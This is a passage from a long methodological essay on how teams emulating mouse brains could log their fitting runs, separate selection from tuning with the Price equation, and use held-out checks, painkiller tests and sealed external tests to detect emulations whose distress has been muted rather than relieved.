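The experiment on the older Gemma came with an unusually full account of its tuning. For the placebo copy, ebt005 published the exact pairs of replies, the settings, the random seed and a log of every training step. The experimenter had fixed the settings in advance and chose not to try others to get a better result. Outsiders can check what the training consisted of, although the full results were still in a private repository.

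A team emulating a mouse brain could keep a similar selection record, logging every run, every parameter change, and what it kept or discarded and why. Someone who sees only the finished emulation can't tell how many squealing versions the team discarded. With the record, they could work out how strongly the fitting selected against squealing and whether an internal marker of pain fell as well.

### What modelers write down now

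Climate scientists also have to set parameters that nobody can measure directly, many of them related to clouds, and they adjust these until the simulated climate resembles the real one. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 modeling centers, 22 of which said they adjusted parameters. But CMIP5, a large international comparison of climate models, didn't require the centers to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modelers regard tuning as tinkering that doesn't belong in the scientific literature, and that some may worry about helping people who reject climate projections. A team whose early emulated mice thrashed and squealed would have at least as much reason to worry about critics.

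Biologists' reporting standard for simulations wouldn't solve this problem. Waltemath, Adams and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum Information About a Simulation Experiment (MIASE)*, ask modelers to supply the parameter values, the starting state and any changes they made to a model before running it. The standard doesn't cover how they arrived at the parameters or why they chose that model, so a team could follow it fully without mentioning that they discarded 900 emulated mice. Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing polychronization*, say that descriptions of spiking neural networks rarely seem to specify even all the parameters. When they do, a first attempt to rebuild the network still typically gives results that don't resemble the original's, sometimes because of a wrong unit or a hidden setting.

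Failed attempts are the least likely to be published. *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science* (Lee, Criss and colleagues, 2019) calls this the modeling file-drawer effect, after the older idea that scientists leave disappointing results in a drawer. Unpublished failures are hard to count, but there is indirect evidence of them. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* (Crüwell and Evans, 2021) describes the share of psychology studies that confirm their own predictions as "incredibly high". Psychologists are probably not that good at predicting, so some must be leaving out failures or revising their predictions afterwards. The worm modelers did better than most by reporting all 160 of their searches.

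### What each entry should contain

For every run, the team should log the following:

| Field | What to log |
|---|---|
| Origin | Run number, time, and any earlier run it came from |
| Settings | Full parameter file, random seed, starting state, software version |
| Target | Recordings used, weight on each feature, effort penalties, stopping rules |
| Scores | Error on each feature separately, as well as the total |
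| Outward signs | Squeals, flight, writhing and hunching, even if they have no weight in the score |
| Internal markers | Activity in chosen pain circuits, and whether anyone used it in fitting |
| Changes by hand | Old and new values, with all measurements before and after |
| Decision | Kept, discarded, altered or stopped early |
| Reason | A sentence written at the time |
| Decider | The person, algorithm or rule responsible |

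Here are three made-up entries, shortened to fit. Pain-circuit activity is 1 in a living mouse at rest.

| | Run 412 | Run 413 | Run 587 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | New parameter set | New parameter set | Copy of run 530 |
| Parameters and seed | File 412, seed 88 | File 413, seed 89 | File 587, seed 12 |
| Target | Calm-cage recordings, equal percentage weights | Same | Same |
| Error, leaving out signs of distress | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
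| Squeals per minute | 6 | 0 | 0.2 (before: 5) |
| Time spent hunched | 0% | 25% | 5% (before: 5%) |
| Pain-circuit activity | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 (before: 2.6) |
| Changes by hand | None | None | Midbrain-to-voice strength cut from 1.0 to 0.3 |
| Decision | Discarded after 40 seconds | Kept | Kept |
| Reason | Body tilted more than 60 degrees | Total error in the best tenth | "Squealing looked like a bug" |
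| Decider | Stopping rule | Search algorithm | Engineer |

The mouse in run 413 is silent, but its pain circuits are slightly more active than those of the squealing mouse that the software discarded, and it spends a quarter of its time hunched. In run 587, the engineer's edit removed nearly all the squeals but left activity in the pain circuits unchanged. If the marker is valid, this is good evidence that the edit lowered the mouse's expression gain without reducing its suffering.

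Software can fill in most of these fields. *NeuroManager* describes a program that automatically saves the input parameters, modified model files, software versions and error messages for each neuroscience simulation. Automatic saving is important because researchers tend not to collect such information unless their own scientific goals require it, as *Metadata practices for simulation workflows* (2024) points out. But only the person who discarded a mouse can explain why, and they should record the reason before they forget it.

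The team should also log which oddities it investigated. Lee and colleagues cite Stephen Jay Gould's observation that mistakes tend to survive when they favor the conclusion a researcher prefers. An engineer will look for a fault when a mouse squeals in an empty cage, but a fault that keeps a mouse silent may go unnoticed. If the log contains 200 investigations of squealing and none of silence, the team has probably fixed faults that cause squealing and left in those that cause silence.

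### Setting the rules before the first run

A record is easier to interpret if the team has said in advance how it will choose. Researchers call this preregistration, and it usually means posting a dated plan online before a study begins. Lee and colleagues give an artificial example in which two models are fitted to the same ten data points. One has the higher correlation and the other has the lower average squared error, so a modeler who chooses the measure after seeing the results can decide which model wins. Similarly, a team emulating a mouse could look at its results and then choose whichever weights favor the quiet mouse.

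A preregistered plan has to be specific. Crüwell and Evans found preregistrations of psychological models that stated little beyond the general approach. If a mouse team wrote only "we will discard abnormal runs," it could discard any run it liked. A criterion such as "we will discard runs that average under 3 centimeters per second over ten minutes" would prevent that. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) says that preregistration is uncommon among people who build predictive models, and recommends it whenever the accuracy of results on held-out data matters.

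Crüwell and Evans consider preregistration a poor fit for building a new model, which involves a lot of trial and error. For this stage, Lee and colleagues recommend "postregistration", a log of every alteration the modelers tried. Ayllón, Railsback and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE*, similarly want environmental modelers to keep the equivalent of a laboratory notebook. A team emulating a mouse brain could keep a log while it explores, then preregister its rules for the final search.

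The mouse project could also hide the squeals from whoever chooses the runs. Lee and colleagues describe a psychology study in which the modeler worked with shuffled memory scores, making every analysis decision and publishing the code before anyone unshuffled the scores. In the mouse project, one person could choose runs from their walking and grooming scores alone, without access to the sound or videos. This would prevent that person from directly favoring quiet mice, but squealing mice might still be rejected because they also walk badly.

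### Separating selection from tuning

Using the record, the team can first compare average squealing across all runs with the average across the runs it kept, then do the same for the marker. If the team also altered the runs it kept, it can use the Price equation to separate the effect of selection from the effect of those alterations.

Price (1970) derived the equation to track gene frequencies from one generation to the next, but also suggested applying it to students on a course. Their average IQ may change between the start and end of the course because some students drop out, because the remaining students' IQs change, or both. Discarding mice is like students dropping out, and tuning is like the remaining students' IQs changing.

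The form given earlier for suffering works for any measured trait $z$:

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

where $w$ is a run's share of the total after the decision divided by its share before. The derivation is short. The new average is $\operatorname{E}[w(z+\Delta z)]$ and the old one is $\operatorname{E}(z)$, so the change is $\operatorname{E}(wz)-\operatorname{E}(z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$. Because $w$ averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of $w$ and $z$.

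Suppose a team starts with four mice, discards two and tunes the other two.

| Mouse | Squeals per minute | Marker | Decision | Squeals after tuning | Marker after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | Discarded | – | – |
| B | 8 | 4 | Discarded | – | – |
| C | 4 | 5 | Kept and tuned | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | Kept and tuned | 1 | 4 |

Here $w$ is 0 for A and B and 2 for C and D. For squealing, the two terms are

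$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=\frac{2\times4+2\times2}{4}-6=-3,\qquad \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)=\frac{2\times(-3)+2\times(-1)}{4}=-2$$

so the average falls from 6 to 1, with 3 of the 5 points due to discarding mice and 2 due to tuning. The average marker falls from 5 to 4.5. By itself, that looks like a little relief. But the terms for the marker are −1 and +0.5, which means that discarding mice lowered it and tuning raised it. The team should be suspicious of its tuning, and it wouldn't have known this from the overall averages.

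For a search with many rounds, the team can repeat this calculation for each round and add up the terms. The record needs an origin field because the team has to know which earlier run each new run came from. If an evolutionary search mixes two parents, each parent can receive half the credit for the offspring.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, not a prediction, and argues that it is useful because it defines selection. Critics have compared it to the advice that you win at football by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone new to football needs to know. The mouse team can use the equation for bookkeeping, but its terms will add up even if the marker is meaningless, so a balanced result is no evidence that the marker works.

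### Whether squealing itself gets a mouse discarded

A negative covariance between $w$ and squealing doesn't mean that anyone, or any part of the software, penalized squealing as such. In this example, the team makes 200 mice and keeps 60:

| | Quiet mice kept | Squealing mice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and groom well | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Walk and groom badly | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

Half of all the mice squealed, but only 30 percent of the kept mice did. Among mice that walked and groomed equally well, though, the team kept squealing and quiet ones at the same rate. It selected against squealing only because squealing mice tended to walk and groom worse. Of the mice that walked well, 80 were quiet and 20 squealed. If the team had kept 46 of those quiet mice and 4 of the squealing ones, squealing itself would have lowered a mouse's chance of being kept.

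Real scores don't fall into two neat groups, so the team would use regression to estimate how $w$ changes with squealing ($z$) when the remaining error ($r$) stays the same. In the form that Frank uses for several traits, the selection term becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=b_z\operatorname{Var}(z)+b_r\operatorname{Cov}(z,r)$$

where $b_z$ and $b_r$ are the separate slopes for squealing and for the remaining error. The first part is direct selection against squealing and the second is indirect. In the table above, $b_z$ is zero and the whole effect is indirect.

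If the remaining error $r$ includes paw movements, a penalty on thrashing will look like a penalty on inaccurate walking, so the team should treat paw movements as a possible sign of distress or do the analysis both ways. A negative $b_z$ doesn't prove that staff disliked the noise, because squealing mice may have had other faults that nobody scored. But if staff repeatedly cite poor walking, and squealing mice fare worse than quiet ones that walk just as badly, the stated reasons are incomplete.

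### Comparing squealing with the marker

If squealing falls during fitting but the marker doesn't, most of the calm probably comes from a lower expression gain. Alternatively, the marker may be insensitive, which is more likely if it hardly varies across all the runs. If both squealing and the marker fall, reduced suffering is more likely, as long as the marker is independent of the fitting and the squealing.

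The team can also estimate how much of the calm to credit to reduced suffering. In the earlier example of 1,000 mice, the answer was 20 percent, but it relied on made-up variances. With a marker in every entry, the team can replace them with data. If $e$ is the logarithm of expressed distress and $m$ is the logarithm of the marker, both measured before any tuning, the estimated share is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m,e)}{\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

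This works if the marker is proportional to suffering apart from random error. Random error makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it in either direction, so even a noisy marker is useful if there are enough runs. (Completely silent mice need separate treatment, because zero has no logarithm.)

A marker that partly reflects the gain is more misleading. Suppose it picks up a fifth of the variation in gain, perhaps because some of the recorded cells help to prepare squeals. In the example, the estimate would rise from 20 to 36 percent, so the team would credit its selection with nearly twice as much relief as it produced. Collecting more runs wouldn't correct this error.

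### What never reaches the record

Even a perfect record of squeals and selection decisions shows only what the fitting favored. It bears on suffering only if the marker used tracks suffering, and for some kinds of distress there may be no good marker yet.

Some tuning also happens before the log begins. Hourdin and colleagues describe climate modelers adjusting single processes first, then whole components such as the ocean, and finally the complete model. A mouse team might tune its midbrain model separately for a year and start the log only when it assembles the whole brain. By then, someone may already have weakened the output that drives vocalization because an early version was too noisy. An engineer who tries a few values on a laptop may not log them either.

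Other omissions could be deliberate, since a company may not want a record of thousands of squealing mice. ebt005 published digital fingerprints of the trained model's files, which change if anybody alters a file. A mouse team could publish a dated fingerprint of its log every day, so that it couldn't rewrite old entries without detection. This wouldn't reveal runs that it never logged, but an auditor could compare the log with the project's computing bills. If the 1,000 logged runs should have taken 2,000 hours of computer time and the company paid for 3,000, a third of that time is unaccounted for.

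### Storing and rerunning discarded mice

With the parameters, seed, starting state and software version, the team can rerun a discarded mouse. This is useful for science, but if emulations can suffer, repeating run 412 to find out why its mouse squealed would put a mouse through the same 40 seconds again. People disagree about whether an exact repeat of a bad experience adds to the total suffering. A team unsure whether its mice feel anything would be unwise to assume that repeats add no suffering.

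An emulated mouse presumably feels nothing while its file is in storage. If the team keeps the file, it might later find and repair the fault, then restart the mouse in better conditions. But anyone who obtains a copy could also run the mouse in pain as many times as they liked, so the team should encrypt the files and require a second person's approval for every rerun. A human emulation raises further problems, because its file would contain someone's memories, and the emulation may have asked, before it stopped, not to be restarted.

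The team could often avoid rerunning an emulated mouse by saving a trace of its neural activity during the original run. Reading a trace doesn't repeat the process that produced it, so it shouldn't cause suffering. The trace may also show what happened in the original run more accurately than a rerun would, since large parallel computers don't always reproduce a simulation exactly. Martin, Bülau and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Brain Ontology*, report that researchers rarely archive the outputs of brain simulations systematically. They propose a format that links each output to the model, settings and steps that produced it.

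Storing the activity traces from an hour-long run of a mouse emulation would take about 10 terabytes, assuming roughly 70 million neurons that fire five times a second on average and eight bytes per spike. A thousand such runs would take 10 petabytes. Saving only a million neurons, chosen from the pain circuits and the pathway that controls the voice, would cut this to about 144 gigabytes an hour. But the team would have to choose them in advance, and a better marker discovered later might depend on cells that it didn't save. For runs that the software stops early, the seconds just before the stop are especially worth saving.

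A trace also can't show what would have happened if the team had changed something, such as whether disconnecting a particular sensor would have stopped the squealing. The team could test some of these changes by rerunning only the sensors and spinal cord, feeding them the signals they received in the original run. This fragment seems much less likely to suffer than a whole brain, though nobody can rule it out. If a test requires the whole brain, the team should rerun the shortest stretch that could answer the question and set the software to stop as soon as the marker rises.

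## What held-out checks can show

A selection record can show that the fitting favored quiet mice. To find out whether the final mouse is comfortable, the team needs held-out checks, which use data or conditions that played no part in fitting or in choosing runs. Builders of brain models already do some of this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two common checks. In one, builders compare a fitted model with neural recordings they kept back. In the other, they give the model a body and compare its behavior with the animal's.

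### Why calm recordings can't expose a muted mouse

Suppose the team has 100 hours of recordings of calm mice, fits its emulation to 80 hours and holds back the other 20. One candidate emulation is comfortable. Another is in constant pain, but the connection from its pain to its voice is close to zero. Both walk, groom and stay silent, so each has, say, a 95 percent chance of matching the held-out hours. Because the chances are equal, a pass shouldn't change the team's opinion about which candidate it has, and neither should a pass on another thousand hours of calm recordings.

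Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that a held-out score estimates how accurate a model will be on new data from the same source. Here the source is calm mice in cages, so a good score is evidence that the emulation will keep behaving like a calm mouse in a cage. To learn about pain, the team needs conditions in which the two candidates would behave differently.

A partial exception is behavior that changes with pain but doesn't look like distress. Li, Bao and Chen (2026), in *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents*, report that rodents in ongoing pain burrow, nest and feed less, and that these behaviors recover with painkillers. An emulated mouse that is in pain but doesn't express distress might still build poor nests. But clumsy virtual paws could also cause poor nests, and if the error score included nest building, the fitting may already have corrected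 the poor nest building.

### Pain-circuit activity that nobody fitted

The most direct check is to compare activity in the emulation's pain circuits with recordings from living mice. This check is held-out only if the team did not fit those circuits to the recordings or look at their activity when choosing among candidates. If the emulated mouse sits quietly while its pain circuits are far more active than those of a comfortable living mouse, the fitting has probably lowered its expression gain without reducing its suffering.

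The amygdala neurons that Corder and colleagues identified are a reasonable marker of pain, but they also respond to other things. Only about a quarter of the neurons that responded to pain responded to nothing else the researchers tried. Some of the others also responded to a foul smell, a loud noise, a puff of air or sugar water. High activity in the whole group could therefore occur when a mouse is drinking sugar water. The pattern of activity across many cells is more informative, and the researchers could use it to tell painful stimuli from other unpleasant ones with high accuracy.

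Low activity can mislead too. When Corder and colleagues injured a nerve in the mice's legs, the resting activity of these neurons didn't rise significantly, although the mice developed signs of chronic pain. But the response to light touch within the pain-responsive group grew to about four times its earlier size. An emulated mouse with a similar fault could show normal resting activity until something lightly touched its paw.

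### Mild challenges

The team can also touch the emulated mouse, or warm the floor slightly, and compare its reaction with a living animal's. If the fitting only repaired a stuck sensor, the emulated mouse should react normally. If the fitting suppressed its expression of distress, its pain circuits should respond about as strongly as the living animal's, but its outward reaction should be weaker.

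A held-out check needs more than one strength of stimulus. In *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, researchers aimed a laser at rats' hind paws at three strengths. The rats pulled their paws away less than 5 percent of the time at the harmless strength and 100 percent of the time at both painful strengths, so counting withdrawals alone would not have distinguished mild from severe heat. The researchers also paired different strengths with different chambers and measured which chamber the rats avoided, which is a better guide to how unpleasant the heat was.

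A weak reaction has several possible causes. In the hot-plate test, a rodent stands on a heated surface until it licks a paw or tries to escape. Li and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell pain relief from suppressed movement in this test. Stress and learning also affect the result.

A normal reaction can also be misleading because many nerve cells respond strongly to a sudden change and then less and less to a constant signal. If fitting exaggerated this tendency in the cells that drive the voice, the mouse would squeal when pinched but not when a sensor had been sending a burning signal for days. Li and colleagues cite clinical evidence that tests using a stimulus can't reliably distinguish painful from painless nerve damage. The team needs some way to detect constant pain.

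### Choices that cost something

An animal in constant pain has a reason to seek relief, whether or not it can squeal. The team could give its mouse a lever that switches on a virtual painkiller, then require more and more presses for each dose. If the mouse will press 50 times for one dose, it is probably uncomfortable, even if it stays quiet.

Researchers already use place preferences to test living animals for relief. In *Upregulation of prefrontal metabotropic glutamate receptor 5 mediates neuropathic pain*, rats with a nerve injury came to prefer the chamber where they had received a drug in the prefrontal cortex. Rats given sham surgery showed no preference, so the drug apparently appealed only to animals that had pain to relieve.

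Animals can also tolerate discomfort to get a reward. In *The Operant Plantar Thermal Assay*, mice had to stand on a painfully hot floor to stay near a reward, and they stayed longer after a dose of the painkiller clonidine. The drug didn't change how far they walked, so it probably hadn't just made them sluggish.

The choice of painkiller matters because some painkillers are pleasant even without pain. In *Effect of Chronic Pain on Fentanyl Self-Administration in Mice*, Wade, Krumenacher and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever for a drink containing fentanyl, a strong opioid. Healthy mice learned to press it. Mice made hypersensitive by inflammation, nerve injury or a chemotherapy drug pressed it no more than a lever that did nothing, although they worked for food as readily as the healthy mice. Someone who took lever pressing as a sign of pain would have concluded that the healthy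 mice were the ones in pain.

Other experiments had different results. According to the review *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents with inflammation drank more fentanyl than usual, but those with nerve injuries didn't, possibly because opioids work less well on nerve pain. Wade and colleagues' experiments had only six to eight mice per group and used different procedures from these, so it isn't clear which result a mouse emulation should reproduce.

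A virtual painkiller should therefore have no appeal of its own. Waung, Maanum and colleagues (2022), in *A diencephalic circuit in rats for opioid analgesia but not positive reinforcement*, found that opioids acting in the lateral habenula, a small brain region that signals bad states, reduced rats' reactions to pain but weren't rewarding to rats that weren't in pain. An emulation team could imitate that effect by changing a few parameters. The team should also offer a dummy lever that changes something irrelevant, and give both levers to a version of the mouse it has good reason to think is comfortable. If the quiet mouse presses 40 times for the painkiller and 10 times for the dummy, while the comfortable one presses 12 and 10 times, the quiet mouse's excess is $(40-10)-(12-10)=28$ presses.

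Finding no excess would be weaker evidence than finding a large one, because a mouse with fixed synapses can't learn what the lever does, and a painkiller may miss the source of the pain. Fitting could also have damaged the desire for relief in particular. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed the opioid-sensitive cells in part of the cingulate cortex in rats. The rats no longer preferred a place where they had received pain relief, but they still preferred a place where they had received cocaine. An emulated mouse with the same damage could work normally for food and ignore the painkiller, so a food test wouldn't expose the fault.

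### Restoring the path to the voice

Unlike researchers working with a living animal, an emulation team can also restore the original settings of the path from the pain circuits to the voice and limbs, leave the rest of the tuned brain alone, and see whether the distress returns.

Restoring the voice connection to its original strength can distinguish two mice that the recordings and the error score couldn't. In the earlier example of the stuck sensor, tuning left the connection into the pain circuit at about 2.83 and the connection to the voice at 0. If the team resets the voice connection to its original 1, the squealing returns at $2.83\times1=2.83$, or 94 percent of its original rate of 3. With the starting strengths swapped, tuning silenced the pain circuit instead, so restoring the voice connection to 3 gives $0\times3=0$, and the mouse stays quiet.

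The team needs a record of the original settings to restore them. If the team chose a quiet mouse from a list and never altered it, there are no earlier settings. The team could instead copy the path from a typical mouse on the list or, better, use strengths measured in living animals.

Squeals can return even if the mouse isn't in pain. The original path may have been too sensitive, like the crying circuits of patients who weep without being sad. To check for this, the team can install the same path in a version of the mouse that it believes is comfortable. If that version squeals too, the path is too sensitive.

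It should also track the marker throughout. The midbrain both drives cries and dampens incoming pain signals, so resetting it could bring back the pain along with the squeals. If the squeals return and the marker doesn't change, the tuning had muted the mouse. If the marker rises as well, the tuning may have given some relief that the reset undid.

Silence is harder to interpret when the tuning has changed thousands of connections. The team may have restored only some of the muted ones, or the old strengths may no longer work with the new settings elsewhere. Before drawing conclusions from the silence, the team should copy only the path from the pain circuit to the voice, without the rest of the brain, then stimulate the circuit briefly and directly to confirm that the signal gets through.

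### What the combined results mean

The table combines the mouse's reaction to a mild challenge with its pain-circuit activity at rest, both compared with those of a comfortable living mouse.

| Outward reaction to the challenge | Pain-circuit activity at rest | Most likely conclusion | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | The calm reflects low suffering | Offer the painkiller, in case the marker misses constant pain |
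| Low | High | The mouse is suffering and muted | Restore the path, then look for the cause of the pain |
| Normal | High | The mouse hides constant pain, or the marker is responding to something else | Offer the painkiller and look for a stuck sensor |
| Low | Low | The mouse is numb, or it is comfortable but couldn't show pain, or the marker has failed | Restore the path and see whether the marker responds to touch |

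The result is easiest to misread when both are low. The emulated mouse may well be comfortable now, but if it were hurt later, nobody would notice. It is not a faithful copy either, since a real mouse would have reacted. A team that cares only about present suffering might accept it, but one that plans to run the mouse for months shouldn't.

### Practice on circuits with a known answer

Nobody knows how often these checks would be wrong. To find out, the team could try them on artificial circuits that it has muted on purpose.

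The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, has been building a suitable model for held-out checks. Its *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes software that grows virtual brain tissue with a known wiring diagram and function, then produces the kind of data a microscope would. Contestants have to rebuild the circuit from that data. Because the organizers made the tissue, they can check the answer exactly, which is impossible for a real brain. In December 2025, the foundation wrote in *Carboncopies Connect* that the challenge was approaching launch and that there was "no validated working model of any brain".

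The Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* describes one of the practice circuits, which has seven neurons and fires when exactly one of its two inputs is active. A team could add an eighth neuron to relay the answer and then weaken the connection to it. The circuit would still compute the right answer, but almost no spikes would leave it. A circuit this small presumably feels nothing, so the team could mute any number of copies.

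A larger version could have a heat sensor, a pool of "pain" neurons and an output that stands for squealing. The team would start with circuits that squeal because their sensors are stuck. It would repair the sensor in some and weaken the output in others until they were as quiet as the repaired ones. It should mute some of these by hand and others by ordinary fitting, which may spread the damage over many connections. Then it would shuffle all the circuits and give them to testers who didn't know which had been repaired and which had been muted.

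If the testers examine 60 muted circuits and clear none of them, the team can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrong passes is below 5 percent, since $0.95^{60}\approx0.046$. But the meaning of a pass also depends on how common muting is. Suppose the checks clear 90 percent of repaired circuits and 5 percent of muted ones. If the two kinds are equally common, about 95 percent of the circuits that pass are repaired. If nine in ten quiet circuits are muted, the figure falls to

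$$\frac{0.1\times0.90}{0.1\times0.90+0.9\times0.05}\approx67\%$$

This practice can show how well a check detects muting, but not whether the marker tracks suffering. The error rates may also be worse in a real mouse brain, where the pain circuits are larger and less well understood. The Carboncopies Foundation says it is almost certain that some of its assumptions about how neurons represent information are wrong or incomplete. Even so, a check that misses muting in a small circuit where the answer is known is unlikely to find it in a brain.

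### How a reserved test gets used up

A check with a 5 percent rate of wrong passes sounds fairly safe. But suppose 50 candidates are all muted and each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx92\%$$

If the team tests the candidate mice one by one, stops at the first that passes and reports only that one, its result will look like a clean pass on held-out data. Each candidate's chance of passing wrongly would have to be about 0.1 percent to keep the total risk of a wrong pass near 5 percent. To confirm a rate that low, the team would have to test about 3,000 muted practice circuits and find no wrong passes.

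The problem gets worse if the team uses each result to improve the next candidate, because the held-out data then become part of the fitting. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 variables each, labeled every record at random with one of two labels, and held out half of the records. They then selected up to 500 variables that correlated with the label in both halves and built a classifier from them. It scored over 63 percent on the held-out half, although any classifier's true accuracy on random labels is 50 percent.

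Their remedy is the reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, set out in more technical detail. The analyst can do anything with the training data but never sees the held-out data directly. A program called Thresholdout answers each question as follows:

1. It calculates the average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
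2. If the two are close, within a threshold that includes some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns very little about the held-out data as long as the model isn't overfitted, and the noise hides the details of any one recording. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the random-number experiment. According to *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), the number of times analysts can use a holdout grows roughly as the square of its size. This limit applies only to answers that reveal overfitting, so Thresholdout can answer far more questions if most of them reveal none.

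But a mouse team would have little data by these standards. The guarantee assumes independent data points, and a thousand squeals from one mouse aren't independent. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula from Dwork and colleagues requires at least

$$\frac{\ln(50/0.05)}{0.1^2}\approx690$$

points to answer 50 questions to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. A laboratory with recordings from 30 mice is nowhere near that. The method also protects only against overfitting. If all the held-out recordings are calm, Thresholdout will very reliably confirm that a muted mouse behaves like a calm one.

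A simpler way to reveal less is to answer only yes or no. Three such answers have at most eight possible combinations, so even if the team adapts to every answer, the risk of a wrong pass on the next test rises at most eightfold, for example from 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes yes-or-no answers, and recommends that scientists explore one set of data freely and use the reserved set only to confirm their findings before publishing.

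Hardt considers it too restrictive to make analysts fix their whole plan in advance. That criticism is fair for everyday development, where a reusable holdout would help. For the final decision about a mouse, though, the team can fix its plan, and a sealed test used once is safer.

Someone outside the team that builds the emulation should hold the sealed data. In the Brain Emulation Challenge, the organizers keep the hidden function and the validation data, and run the test. For a mouse emulation, an independent animal laboratory could record how mice respond to mild challenges, keep the recordings private, and test the emulation on its own computers. It should return only a pass or a fail, and log every submission so that the team can't secretly submit 50 versions. The team shouldn't choose or pay the laboratory directly, because a laboratory that depends on the team's approval has a reason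 to be lenient. The emulation might be able to suffer, so the laboratory also needs rules about when to run its copy and when to delete it.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

These checks look for suffering that fitting may have hidden. A more ambitious plan is to build only minds that people can understand and to keep them from suffering. *Digital Suffering* (Saad 2023) summarizes one such plan, called Access, Monitor, Prevent, which Saad and Adam Bradley published in 2022.

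Access means creating an advanced digital system only if a normal human could be gradually changed into it while every part kept doing the same job. The argument for this starts with a surgeon who replaces someone's neurons with equivalent chips, no more than a tenth of the brain at a time. If the person's experience were very different at the end, it would presumably have changed a good deal at some step. The surgeon could then switch back and forth between the neurons and chips swapped at that step, making an apple look red and then green, while the person insisted that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find this implausible in a rational person, so they conclude that experience is similar before and after the full replacement. The argument is less convincing if experience could change at every step by too little to notice.

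Monitoring means tracking the system's internal states, and prevention means keeping it out of states with the markers of suffering. Saad thinks brain emulation suits the plan well because an emulation works much like the original brain.

A muted emulation would fail the access test, because its path to the voice no longer does the same job. For the same reason, the plan doesn't allow builders simply to remove a "pain center". This is a strength, but the test requires the team to know how every part of the emulation works, and fitting leaves much of that undetermined. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that verification is a formidable problem. A strict access test would also rule out most fitting, because early versions of an emulation don't work like any normal brain. The plan starts from humans, who can describe their experiences, so it would need an extension to cover mice.

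The plan also assumes that humans don't suffer unless certain markers are present, including reports and neural signatures. If some kinds of suffering have no known marker, the monitor will miss them.

Trying to prevent suffering can also make the markers less reliable. If software changes the emulation's parameters whenever a marker rises, it may weaken the marker without reducing the suffering. Changing what the emulation experiences, for example by cooling a hot floor, is safer because it leaves the parameters unchanged. If the team does change the parameters, it should check the result with a marker that the software never used.

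### Whether markers are just behavior in disguise

Corder and colleagues associated certain amygdala neurons with pain partly because mice tried harder to escape when those neurons were more active. A critic could object that this makes the approach circular. The emulation team uses a neural marker because it distrusts squealing and flight, but on this objection, researchers trust the marker only because it agrees with those behaviors.

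Researchers validate the marker in living mice, in which nobody has altered the path from pain to behavior. The team then uses it in an emulation, in which somebody may have altered that path. Similarly, a mechanic can check a new fuel gauge against a working one, then rely on the new gauge after the old one breaks. The objection would be decisive if the team validated the marker in the emulation instead.

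More than one kind of behavior also supports the marker, since silencing the cells reduced both escape and avoidance but not reflexes. In people, researchers can compare brain activity with what patients say and check that both change with injury and painkillers.

A fall in the marker might still mean only a weaker urge to escape. The emulated cells might also have a different function from the living ones, so the team should silence both and compare the effects. The team can't avoid assuming that an animal's behavior is normally some evidence of how the animal feels, but anyone who rejects that assumption has no evidence about pain in living mice either.

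### Tests that may hurt

The challenge tests have an ethical problem. If the mouse can suffer, pinching it to find out is cruel, and a muted mouse can't show how much the test hurts.

Most of the checks don't require a painful stimulus. The team can read the marker in an undisturbed mouse, and restoring the path to the voice shouldn't add to its pain as long as the marker stays steady. Offering a painkiller may even help it. Li and colleagues say that researchers who work with living animals should prefer tests that cause little stress, partly because stress distorts the results, and the same reasons apply here. The team could read the marker first, then restore the path and offer the painkiller, and use a painful stimulus only if it still needs to.

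Even then, the team may not have to cause pain. In experiments by Corder and colleagues, light touch activated 18 percent of the pain-responsive neurons and a slightly firmer touch activated 31 percent. The team could compare the emulation with living mice over this range and see whether its outward reaction increases as theirs does. A muted emulation would probably react too weakly to the firmer touch. The comparison wouldn't show how it responds to severe pain, but the team has no good reason to test that in an emulation that already fails with mild stimuli.

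A touch that is mild for a healthy mouse can hurt one with a nerve injury, so the team should start with a touch weaker than the animal would normally notice. The team should also set a limit for the marker in advance and have the software stop the test when the marker reaches that limit. They can't use squealing as the signal to stop, because the test is meant to find mice that can't squeal.

Skipping the test can also cause suffering. Testing 20 copies for ten minutes each adds up to about three hours of mild discomfort. If the team skips the test and a laboratory runs 500 copies of a muted mouse for one day, those copies spend a total of 12,000 hours in pain. This comparison justifies brief, mild tests before anyone uses an emulation widely, but not severe tests or repeats of a test whose result is already clear. If a mouse does work hard for the painkiller, the team should leave the painkiller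 on after the test while it looks for the cause.
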